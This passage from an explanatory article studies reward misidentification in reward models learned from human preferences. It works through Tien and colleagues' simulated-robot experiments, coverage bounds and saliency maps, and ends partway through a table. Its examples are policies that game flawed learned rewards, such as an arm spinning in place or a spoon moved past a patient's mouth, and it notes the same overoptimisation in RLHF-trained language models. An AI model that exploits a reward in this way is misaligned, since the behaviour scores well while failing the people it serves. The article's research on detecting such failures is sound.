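# Causal confusion and reward misidentification in reward models learned from preferences

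## What is reward misidentification, and how is it tested for?

Reward misidentification is a failure of AI systems that learn their goals from human judgements. Developers train a network, the reward model, to score behaviour so that its scores match people's choices between pairs of examples. Even when the scores match those choices almost perfectly, including on pairs outside the training data, a robot or program trained to earn high scores can still do the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) named the failure and made the first systematic study of it, on simulated robots, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The cause is often causal confusion, in which the reward model relies on something that accompanied good behaviour in its training data but did not make it good.

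### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and takes an action. For a robot arm, the state might list joint angles, speeds and the position of a target, and the action might be a torque at each joint. The agent picks its actions using a policy, which here is a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run or clip. A reward function gives a number to every state and action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward.

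Someone has to supply the reward function, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is unclear how to write one for a task like scrambling an egg. They instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model fitted to 900 of these answers, which took less than an hour to give, was enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

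Fitting a reward model to choices takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers trajectory B to trajectory A as

$$P(\tau_B \succ \tau_A)=\frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)}+e^{r(\tau_B)}},\qquad r(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r(s,a),$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards for each state $s$ and action $a$ along the trajectory. Take two trajectories of three steps. A earns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 1.0. B earns 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 2.5. The probability of choosing B is then $e^{2.5}/(e^{1.0}+e^{2.5}) = 12.18/14.90$, or about 0.82.

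The probability depends only on the gap of 1.5, so adding 10 to the reward at every step of both trajectories leaves it at 0.82. A learned reward therefore has no meaningful zero, and its raw values can't be meaningfully compared with those of the true reward (the function that generates the labels in a simulated experiment). Two behaviours can still be compared under the same learned reward, and one of the tests below relies on this.

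Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to maximise the probability of all the recorded choices together:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat r_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $\tau_j$ is the preferred trajectory in each pair, and $\hat r_\theta$ is the learned reward. The pair in the example contributes a factor of 0.82 if the labeller picked B and 0.18 if the labeller picked A. In the second case, training narrows or reverses the gap.

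This expression does not include the labeller's reasons. A label covers a whole trajectory and, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) notes, carries at most one bit of information. Any feature that tends to separate the preferred trajectories from the others will raise the likelihood, whether or not the labeller cared about it.

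### Causes, companions and hidden inputs

Tien and colleagues represent this in a causal diagram. Causal features of the state and action, $x$, determine the true reward, while distractor features, $z$, have no influence on it. The reward model's input includes both kinds and doesn't distinguish them. The true reward and a noise term $\eta$, which represents the labeller's biases and mistakes, together determine the labels.

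In Reacher, one of the test tasks, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty on the torques, so the causal inputs are the torques and the offset between fingertip and target. The other eight of the thirteen inputs are distractors that don't affect the true reward. They are the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the angular velocities and the target's coordinates.

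An irrelevant input can cause harm when it correlates with the labels, but not when it varies independently of everything else. The diagram allows two ways for this correlation to arise. A distractor may share a cause with a causal feature. Tien and colleagues produced good and bad trajectories by mixing different shares of random actions into an expert policy. The share of random actions affects how close the arm gets to its target, and it can also affect how fast the joints swing. The correlation may also come from how the data were collected. Hwang and colleagues describe a robot that should learn to pick up a box large enough to hold toys, but every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model that scores redness fits those labels exactly as well as one that scores size, but picks the wrong box when the colours are swapped.

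A second version of the diagram shows partial observability by adding features $u$ that influence the true reward but are not given to the reward model. For example, a labeller watching a feeding robot may care whether the food stays on the spoon, while the reward model receives only the spoon's position. Training then has to fit the model to the labels using only that position.

The diagram shows a typical way that reward learning fails, but Tien and colleagues caution that there are others. A feature may matter in one context and be irrelevant in another. A reward model may also use a causal feature in the wrong way. In their feeding task, the network learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth, although it was the absolute distance that mattered. Causal confusion, in the narrow sense of relying on a distractor, is therefore only one cause of reward misidentification.

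The same distinction between causal factors and distractors applies beyond robotics. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws it for the reward models that developers use to train language models. The causal factors are whatever makes a response good, and the distractors include its length and style.

### The definition and the checks behind it

Tien and colleagues call a learned reward misidentified when it has low error on held-out preferences but a policy trained on it earns poor true reward. Testing for this requires knowing the true reward, so they used the simulator's own reward function to label preference pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a policy on the learned reward alone. They also trained a reference policy directly on the true reward.

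The check on test error used 1,770 comparisons among 60 trajectories the reward model had never seen. High accuracy on these comparisons rules out the ordinary explanations for a bad model, such as too little data, too small a network or overfitting. But the test covers only trajectories from the same source as the training data, not those the policy will later produce.

The researchers next run the preference-trained policy and compare the total true reward it earns with that of the reference policy. A large shortfall shows that something went wrong, but not where. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) had raised this problem in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. When a policy behaves badly, either the reward model learned the wrong thing, or it learned the right thing and reinforcement learning failed to find a policy that scores well on it. Reinforcement learning fails often enough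 to make the second explanation plausible.

The remaining check separates the two by scoring both policies with the learned reward. Write $\hat R(\pi)$ for the average total that the learned reward gives to policy $\pi$. Suppose that

$$\hat R(\pi_{\text{pref}}) > \hat R(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

although the preference-trained policy earns far less true reward. Then reinforcement learning did what it was supposed to do, at least to the extent of finding a policy that beats the good one by the measure it had. A better training algorithm could only end at a policy with a still higher learned reward, and the reference policy does not have one. The fault lies in the reward.

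If the inequality is reversed, the learned reward ranks the good policy higher, but training failed to find a comparable policy. Tien and colleagues found this case in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In each pair of numbers below, the preference-trained policy comes first and the reference policy second.

| Training comparisons | Validation accuracy | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
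| 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 / 676 | 2,968 / 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 |

The policies trained with the smallest and largest datasets did similarly badly on true reward, but the learned rewards show that they failed for different reasons. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the trained policy above the reference policy even though it ran worse, which is misidentification. With 52,326, the reward model scored the reference policy more than four times as high as the trained one, so the poor result came from policy training. Tien and colleagues concluded that the reward learned from the larger dataset was more or less aligned and that better-tuned training would probably have succeeded. That is plausible for a task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, but the check cannot establish it, because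 some policy that nobody found might outscore the reference and still run badly.

Recent work on robot planning uses a similar control. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied a planner that simulates 256 candidate action sequences at every step and weights them by their learned reward, then gave the same planner the true reward. On HalfCheetah, with labels from crowd workers, searching harder lowered the true return from 480 to 262 under the learned reward but raised it from 884 to 980 under the true one, so the learned reward caused the drop. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, searching harder lowered the return even with the true reward (from 575 to 396), so the planner caused part of the loss there. Accuracy on held-out labels gave little indication of these problems, staying between 0.75 and 0.97 across all tasks. In one of those tasks, a robot arm using a reward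 learned from human labels failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, although the simple imitation policy that the planner started from had opened it every time.

Averages can also hide a failure. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robot policies trained on visual reward models succeeded more often as training went on, but also went for the wrong object more often. The reward model continued to separate successes from failures, so neither its accuracy nor the policies' success rate revealed the problem.

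### Where the idea came from

The idea of causal confusion came to reward learning from imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's actions directly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light. It fits the recorded data well but fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking and stays off until somebody brakes.

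"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of several standard tasks. In the video game Pong, the policy with the extra input had lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played. The paper also cites earlier driving experiments by other researchers, in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better but had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Held-out demonstrations cannot expose the mistake because the expert produced them too, so the correlation still holds. Once the policy is acting, its own actions determine what it sees, a change in the data called distribution shift.

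Michaud and colleagues applied the brake light example to reward learning, with a reward model that gives credit for braking when the light is on. The distribution shift is probably more severe in reward learning than in imitation, because an imitator drifts into unfamiliar states by accident, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever states the reward model scores highly.

Researchers in preference learning had reported anecdotal examples of reward misidentification for some years. Christiano and colleagues found that if they collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them.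 In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed. This suggests that the problem was in the reward model, since the agents did succeed in raising the predicted reward.

In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the learned reward is at fault. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, used only three comparisons to teach a simulated robot to pick up trash and avoid a grey border zone. Being in the white central area correlated strongly with the preferred trajectories but was not the reason for the preferences. The standard method learned a reward with a large weight on trash and a small positive weight on the white area, and its policy collected 2.6 pieces per run. A policy that hedged across many candidate rewards collected 8.4. Javed and colleagues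 suspected that the weaker policy had settled into a local maximum, staying in the white area for its small steady reward. If so, the failure was partly due to policy training as well as the reward, and scoring both policies under the learned reward would have helped to check this.

### How it differs from goal misgeneralization

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines such cases as those in which a system remains competent in a new situation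 but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct.

The CoinRun failure closely resembles reward misidentification, since in both a model learns something that correlates with the intended goal in the training data instead of the goal itself. But CoinRun's reward function correctly gives zero to a run that misses the coin, whereas a misidentified reward function gives a high score to behaviour that its designers wanted to prevent.

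The remedy depends on whether the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, because the correct reward could then train the policy to seek the coin. More training on a misidentified reward doesn't help, because the policy only gets better at earning the wrong reward. The reward model, its data or its inputs have to change.

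Reward misidentification is harder to distinguish from goal misgeneralization if one treats the reward model and the policy as a single system that learns from labels. That system may end up with the wrong goal even if all the labels are correct, which fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Their examples include InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on a reward learned from human preferences. Tien and colleagues distinguish the two problems by the reward used to train the policy, which is the true reward in goal misgeneralization and an incorrect learned reward in reward misidentification, though a single policy can have both problems.

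## How can a reward model pass its test and still mislead a policy?

A reward model passes its test if it correctly scores the behaviour in its data. A policy trained on it then behaves differently from anything in the data, and the model's scores for that new behaviour can be badly wrong without affecting the test result. Two examples with small, invented numbers show how this happens. They simplify real cases from experiments by Tien and colleagues, in which a feeding robot moved its spoon past the patient's head and a reaching arm spun in place.

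### A spoon that goes past the mouth

Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind the head. The true reward at each step is $-|d|$, so it increases as the spoon gets closer to the mouth from either side. Suppose that the reward model has learned to give $d$ as the reward, and that the spoon stays in front of the face in all the training runs.

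| Run | Positions | Learned total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run 1 | −3, −2, −1 | −6 | −6 |
| Training run 2 | −3, −2, 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Training run 3 | −3, −3, −3 | −9 | −9 |
| Run behind the head | −1, 2, 5 | +6 | −8 |

In front of the face, $d$ and $-|d|$ are the same number. The learned reward therefore ranks every pair of training runs correctly, and would do so for any number of further runs of this kind. But it scores the run behind the head above all of them, and even above a run that holds the spoon at the mouth throughout, which gets a total of 0 from both rewards.

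One comparison could expose the error. A labeller who saw the run behind the head next to training run 1 would choose training run 1 (−6 to −8). The learned reward favours the run behind the head by 12, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the labeller's choice a probability of $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{6})$, or about 0.000006. Training maximises the product of such probabilities, and this factor would shrink the product more than 160,000-fold, creating a strong push to lower the reward behind the head. A comparison with training run 3 would not expose the error. That run never gets near the mouth and is worse than the run behind the head (−9 to −8), so the learned reward ranks the pair correctly.

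Nothing in the training runs favours $d$ over $-|d|$, or over any other function that equals $d$ in front of the face. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same preferences over trajectories. They worked out exactly which differences stay hidden when a learner has unlimited comparisons of every trajectory possible in the environment. Even then, the reward can take any value on transitions the agent can't reach from its starting states. Real datasets leave out far more than these transitions, and the same reasoning applies to whatever they leave out.

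A network's output for those missing states depends on its inductive bias, meaning which of the many functions that fit the data its training tends to produce. The networks in Tien and colleagues' experiments had two hidden layers of leaky ReLU units, which can only compute functions made up of straight pieces. Such a network needs a bend at the mouth to represent $-|d|$, but it can fit runs that stop at the mouth without one. The reward learned for the feeding task had a nearly constant slope in this direction, whereas the slope of a correct reward would have reversed behind the head. The data may have included a few runs behind the head, but most approached from the front.

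### A small bonus for speed

The spoon's position is a causal feature that the reward model used wrongly. A distractor can do similar damage even if the model gives it very little weight. Take a robot arm that should bring its fingertip to a target, and suppose that the learned reward per step is

$$\hat r = -\text{distance} + 0.05\times\text{speed},$$

while the true reward is just minus the distance. If speeds in the data stay below 2, the bonus never exceeds 0.1 per step. It can reverse the order of two equally long runs only if their average distances from the target differ by less than 0.1. In a dataset that mixes good runs with clumsy ones, few pairs are that close, so the bonus hardly affects test accuracy.

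At a speed of 100, however, the bonus is 5 per step. Suppose the fingertip can never be more than 2 units from the target. Ignoring the target then lowers the learned reward by at most 2 per step, while spinning at any speed above 40 raises it by more than 2. An arm that spins at 100 with an average distance of 1.5 gets 3.5 per step from the learned reward and −1.5 from the true one. An arm that rests on the target gets 0 from both.

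A small weight therefore matters when the policy can push the feature far beyond its range in the data. Removing such a weight does little to improve the fit to the training labels and may slightly worsen it. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, states with high reward tended to have slightly higher joint speeds, so a small positive weight on speed helped fit the labels.

Mixing random actions into an expert policy probably also kept speeds in the data low. Spinning doesn't help the expert, and random torques push a joint one way and then the other, so they rarely build up much speed. A policy rewarded for speed can push the same way at every step and build up more.

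### How much can the error grow?

Both examples have a small error on the data and a large one on the states that the policy visits. A standard result limits how far apart the two can be. Let $e(s,a)$ be the absolute difference between the learned and true rewards for a state and action. (The learned reward has no natural zero, so assume that someone has already added the constant that best lines it up with the true one.) Let $\mu_D(s,a)$ be the share of steps in the data that have this state and action, and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ the share of the policy's own steps. The policy's average error is then

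$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}\,\mu_D(s,a)\,e(s,a)\;\le\;C\sum_{s,a}\mu_D(s,a)\,e(s,a),$$

$$\text{where}\quad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}.$$

Replacing every ratio with the largest one, $C$, gives the inequality. The average error on the policy's states is therefore at most $C$ times the average error on the data. Jiang and Xie (2025) state this as a lemma in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* and call $C$ the concentrability coefficient.

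The learned reward's error limits how much true reward the policy can lose, because a policy's return is the average reward over the states and actions it visits (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*). Suppose a policy scores at least as high on the learned reward as a good reference policy. Its true return can be lower only if the learned reward overrates it, underrates the reference policy, or both. The true shortfall per step is therefore at most the learned reward's average error on the policy's states and actions plus its average error on the reference policy's.

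Suppose that whenever the spoon is behind the head, it is 3 units behind. The learned reward there is +3 and the true reward is −3, an error of 6, while the error in front of the face is zero. If the trained policy spends 80% of its steps with the spoon behind the head, its average error is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The table shows how the bound changes as the data include fewer steps with the spoon behind the head, assuming that the reward model makes the same mistake each time.

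| Share of data behind the head | Average error on data | C | Bound on policy's error | Policy's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 80 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 800 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| None | 0 | infinite | none | 4.8 |

Each tenfold cut in coverage reduces the reward model's error on its data tenfold, while the policy's error stays the same. In the last row, the error on the data is zero and $C$ involves dividing by zero, which Jiang and Xie count as infinity. The bound then allows an error of any size.

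The bound equals the actual error in the first three rows only because all the error is in the place with the highest ratio. Usually it is much looser. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proved a similar bound on the reward that a policy loses, using the same kind of ratio, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Even if the data cover all transitions evenly, their ratio can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 cells and four actions.

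A high ratio doesn't guarantee failure either. The learned reward may happen to be right in places the data don't cover, or the policy's choices may make no difference there. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so every policy earns the same reward.

Some knowledge of the reward's form can make the bound finite even where data are missing. Jiang and Xie describe a tighter ratio for linear models, which compares how strongly the policy and the data vary each combination of features. In the arm example, if the error is known to be proportional to speed, then an error of 0.05 in data with speeds around 1 implies an error of 5 at speeds around 100.

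In the spoon example, a linear model that has both $d$ and $|d|$ as inputs could represent the true reward, but it could still learn the wrong one. The sum $d+|d|$ is zero in every training state, so the data don't determine how much weight it should have, and it becomes positive as soon as the spoon passes the mouth.

Nobody can work out $C$ in advance, because it depends on the policy that training will produce. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives guarantees for two ways of choosing a policy. The first chooses the policy that maximises the learned reward, and its guarantee depends on how well the data cover all the policies that might score highest. The second marks down uncertain rewards, and it needs good coverage only of the best policy.

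### Errors that cancel out in the totals

The bound starts from the average error per step, but preference labels compare whole trajectories, so a reward model can get every trajectory's total reward right while getting the rewards for individual steps wrong.

Suppose the learned reward is 1 too high in state A and 1 too low in state B, and every two-step run in the data visits each state once. The errors cancel within each run, so the model predicts every comparison correctly. If a policy stays in A for both steps, however, the model overestimates its total reward by 2. The data cover both states well (the policy visits A only twice as often as the runs in the data do, so $C$ is 2), but they include no run that stays in A.

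Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this difficulty is general. Their worst-case tasks keep the per-step ratio below a fixed limit, yet every learning method falls short of the best policy by an amount that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows. Learning depends on the ratio for whole trajectories, which can be as large as $C^H$ when the per-step ratio is $C$ and runs last $H$ steps. With a per-step ratio of 2 and runs of 50 steps, that is about $10^{15}$. Ordinary tasks need not be this bad, but good coverage of individual states doesn't guarantee a good reward.

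### Policy training looks for overestimates

The problem so far applies to any policy that visits new states, but it is worse for a policy trained on the learned reward, because training steers it towards high scores. Such a policy goes to unfamiliar states that the reward model overrates and mostly stays away from those it underrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)*, a survey for statisticians, describes the same problem in language models, where a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons in its data while optimisation concentrates on outputs where its errors are large.

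McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, observed this in a small grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward was for staying in the inside room. The agent that gathered the data mostly stayed there, so the reward model had little data on the outside room and sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any inside. These errors did little harm to the original agent because it rarely visited those squares. McKinney and colleagues then froze each reward model and computed a new policy for it from scratch. Some of the new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

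The same thing happens with hand-written rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as the cars drive much as people do. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation between speed and short commutes broke down, and commutes became longer than before. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on a learned reward.

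### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

Held-out accuracy is a reliable measure of one thing, which is how often the reward model will be right about new pairs from the same source. Jiang and Xie give the usual guarantee. With $n$ independent test examples, the measured error rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true error rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,770 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 3 percentage points. (Tien and colleagues' 1,770 test comparisons were all the possible pairs of 60 trajectories, so they were not independent and the real margin is wider.) A larger test set narrows the margin, but the rate it estimates is still the rate for that source. If the source never produces a spoon behind the head, then a model that scores $d$ and a model that scores $-|d|$ get identical results on every possible test set.

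Accuracy can also mislead when the test examples come from a different source than the policy's training prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured how well accuracy predicts which of several reward models will produce the best language model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the policy's training prompts, and even correlated negatively with the resulting model's quality.

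A test can still miss a reward model's error if the source of its runs produces the revealing behaviour only occasionally. Suppose 1% of runs go behind the head. A test set of 60 runs then has a 55% chance of containing no such run. If it contains one, that run appears in only 59 of the 1,770 possible pairs. A reward model that got all 59 wrong and every other pair right would still score 96.7%.

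## What did policies do when trained on misidentified rewards?

Tien and colleagues (ICLR 2023) ran their main experiments on three simulated robot arms. Their reward models ranked 93% to 98% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them failed at their tasks. One spun its arm in place, one moved a spoon past its patient's mouth, and one circled the end of its arm beside an itch it should have scratched. In every task, the reward model scored this behaviour above that of a reference policy that did the task properly.

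### The three tasks

Reacher, the task with the two-jointed arm, is the simplest. In the Farama Foundation's *Reacher* documentation, a run lasts 50 steps, the torque at each joint lies between −1 and 1, and the target appears at random within 0.2 units of the arm's base. The true reward at each step is

$$r=-\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}}-p_{\text{target}}\rVert-(a_1^2+a_2^2),$$

where $p$ stands for a position and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two torques. Both terms are costs, so the total for a run can't rise above zero.

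Feeding and Itch Scratching are tasks in a simulator for robots that help disabled people, introduced in *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019). In Feeding, a seven-jointed robot arm has to bring a spoonful of small spheres, which represent food, to a person's mouth without spilling. The person's head starts at a random angle. In Itch Scratching, the robot arm has to reach a random spot on the person's right arm with a small tool and make small scratching movements there, using less than 10 newtons of force. Each run lasts 200 steps, or 20 simulated seconds.

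The true reward in both tasks is a weighted sum:

$$r=-w_1\,\text{distance}-w_2\,\lVert a\rVert+w_3\,\text{task}+\text{comfort}.$$

The distance is from the tool to its target, and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the size of the action. The task term depends on how much food is in the mouth or on the floor, or on whether the robot has scratched the itch. The comfort term penalizes things a patient would probably dislike, such as a fast-moving arm, hard contact or food that enters the mouth too quickly. Erickson and colleagues set these penalties by hand, based on their guess at what patients want, with a weight of 1.0 for spilling food on the person and 0.25 for speed.

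Tien and colleagues added inputs, including the amount of food in the mouth and on the floor, to the simulator's usual ones. The reward models therefore had all the information that the true reward depends on, so missing inputs can't explain the failures. Tien and colleagues classed 21 of the 40 inputs in Feeding as distractors, including the robot's joint angles and the position of the patient's head, and 23 of the 42 in Itch Scratching.

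### How they made the data

The runs came from an expert policy with random actions mixed in. The chance of a random action at each step was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so the runs ranged from expert to completely random.

The method comes from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), in which Brown, Goo and Niekum added noise to an imitation policy to rank its runs without human labels. A noisier policy should do worse on average, so the noise level can serve as the label. Tien and colleagues used noise only to vary the runs and took the labels from the true reward.

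The largest dataset had 324 runs, and the researchers compared all 52,326 possible pairs (324 × 323 / 2). The resulting labels give a complete, error-free ranking of the runs. This is far better information than human labellers usually provide, and Tien and colleagues chose it to give reward learning a good chance of success.

The reward model had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, or about 10,000 weights for Reacher. The researchers stopped training it once the error on a separate validation set had not improved for ten passes through the data. They then trained the policies, both preference-trained and reference, for a million steps each. They repeated all this with three random seeds (different random starting points) and averaged the results.

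### The scores

In each pair of numbers, the preference-trained policy comes first and the reference policy second.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

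In all three tasks, the preference-trained policy earned more learned reward but much less true reward, so all three learned rewards were misidentified. Accuracy on the training pairs was about the same as on the test pairs (95.4%, 98.7% and 95.4%), so overfitting doesn't explain the misidentification.

These accuracies do suggest that something was wrong. Since the true reward generated every label, a reward model that had learned it exactly would have ranked all 1,770 test pairs correctly. The Reacher model got about 60 wrong, and the Itch Scratching model about 127. With human labels, such errors would be ambiguous, because people make mistakes and contradict each other. A developer who saw 96.6% accuracy might reasonably blame the remaining errors on the labellers.

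The Reacher policy did worse than an arm that never moves. The arm is about 0.2 units long, so its fingertip can't be more than about 0.4 from the target, and the distance penalty over 50 steps is at most about 20 points. The policy lost 42.7 points, so more than half of its loss must have come from the penalty on torque.

In the feeding task, the policy earned 156 points less than the reference policy, even though it succeeded in 60% of runs. A run can count as a success and still score badly because the true reward continues to penalize distance, spilled food and contact with the patient after some food has reached the mouth.

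The averages come from only three seeds and don't show how much the seeds differed. This probably doesn't affect the conclusion that the policies failed, because the gaps in true reward are large, but it matters more for the exact success rates. The code that Tien and colleagues released for Reacher tests each policy on 100 runs. If they did the same for Itch Scratching, its 1.3% success rate is about 4 successes in 300 runs.

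### Which inputs were responsible?

The scores show that the rewards were wrong, but not what the networks had learned. To find out, the researchers used gradient saliency maps, which Michaud and colleagues had adapted for learned rewards in 2020. They ran the trained policy once and passed every step of the run through the reward network. For each input $x_i$ at each step $t$, they computed

$$g_{i,t}=\frac{\partial \hat r(s_t,a_t)}{\partial x_i},$$

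the rate at which the learned reward changes as that input increases. The map is a grid of these gradients, with one row per input and one column per step. A positive gradient means that a slightly higher value of the input would raise the learned reward.

A gradient describes only small changes, and an input with a small gradient can still have a large effect if it changes a lot. Tien and colleagues therefore made a second map, which shows how far each input ranged during the run. If the gradient stays roughly constant, the input's total effect on the learned reward is about

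$$\Delta\hat r\approx g_i\times(\max x_i-\min x_i).$$

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The gradients for the two angular velocities were positive but small, so the saliency map alone would make them look unimportant. The second map showed that their ranges were very large. The sines, cosines and torques always lie between −1 and 1, and the target's coordinates and the fingertip's offset from it are fractions of a unit. Angular velocity has no comparable limit, so even a small bonus for it can outweigh everything else.

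The reward model correctly gave a lower score to a test run in which the arm folded up than to one in which the arm reached the target. It got the order wrong only when the folded arm also spun.

The Reacher map showed two more errors. The learned reward increased with the fingertip's offset from the target in one direction when it should have decreased. It also lacked the true reward's penalty on torque. The policy could therefore apply any amount of torque without being penalised, which helps to explain why it lost so many points.

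In Feeding, the policy moved the spoon up to the head and behind it, because the learned reward kept rising with the spoon's offset from the mouth. Tien and colleagues plotted this offset against the true reward and found many more low-reward states in front of the mouth than behind it. The data therefore contained plenty of evidence that a spoon too far in front of the face is bad, but little evidence about a spoon too far behind the mouth. The reward model did learn other parts of the task, and correctly gave a lower score to a run that spilled the food than to one that fed the patient.

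In Itch Scratching, the policy turned the last section of the arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch. The map had large positive gradients for the movements of the last two joints. An action in Assistive Gym is a change in each joint's angle, so a bonus for positive actions rewards the robot for turning those joints the same way continuously, which is consistent with the circling. The gradients for the tool's offset from the itch showed the same error as in Feeding, because the data again came mostly from one side of the target. In the test runs, the reward model correctly scored flailing below scratching. The circling was also a kind of flailing, but random actions would rarely produce it.

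Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model for a small grid world where the agent should get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The model received pictures of the grid before and after each move. A saliency map showed that it mostly ignored the picture before the move, which it would need to see where the goal had been. The researchers guessed that it had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible, because an agent that reaches the goal covers it up. They checked this with made-up pictures. The reward was close to 1 when they deleted the goal and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even if the agent had just reached the first.

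A policy trained on the wrong rule did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals, because reaching a goal was still the best way to raise the learned reward. A map can therefore reveal a real error that does no harm in practice. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the errors did affect behaviour. The arm in Reacher spun, and the spoon went past the mouth.

### What happened when the researchers removed the distractors?

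Tien and colleagues tested their explanation more directly by removing the distractors from the reward model's inputs. In Reacher, this left only the fingertip's offset from the target and the two torques. The preference-trained policy then did much better on the true reward. They also removed the distractors a few at a time, using a dataset of 7,140 pairs, and found that performance improved almost linearly as they removed more.

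Accuracy on the validation and test pairs also rose slightly. The training data must have contained some evidence that the distractors were irrelevant, but not enough to keep the network from using them. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to expect a large improvement in the policy.

This is good evidence that the distractors caused the failure in Reacher, since the runs and labels stayed the same. Their correlation with the labels may not have been the only reason, because removing them also cut the number of inputs from thirteen to five, which makes the reward function easier to learn. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by replacing the distractors with random numbers.

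Removing the distractors didn't help in Feeding. Tien and colleagues explain that the main error there involved the spoon's offset from the mouth, which stayed in the inputs because it is a causal feature. Their choice of distractors may also have contributed. They removed the spoon's current position, although the comfort term depends on both its current and previous positions. Without the current position, the reward model lacks the information to compute the spoon's speed.

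The researchers also measured how far each policy moved from the preference data. They trained a classifier to tell the policy's steps from the steps in the data, and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

| Task | KL divergence with distractors | KL divergence without distractors |
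|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 4.7 | 7.0 |
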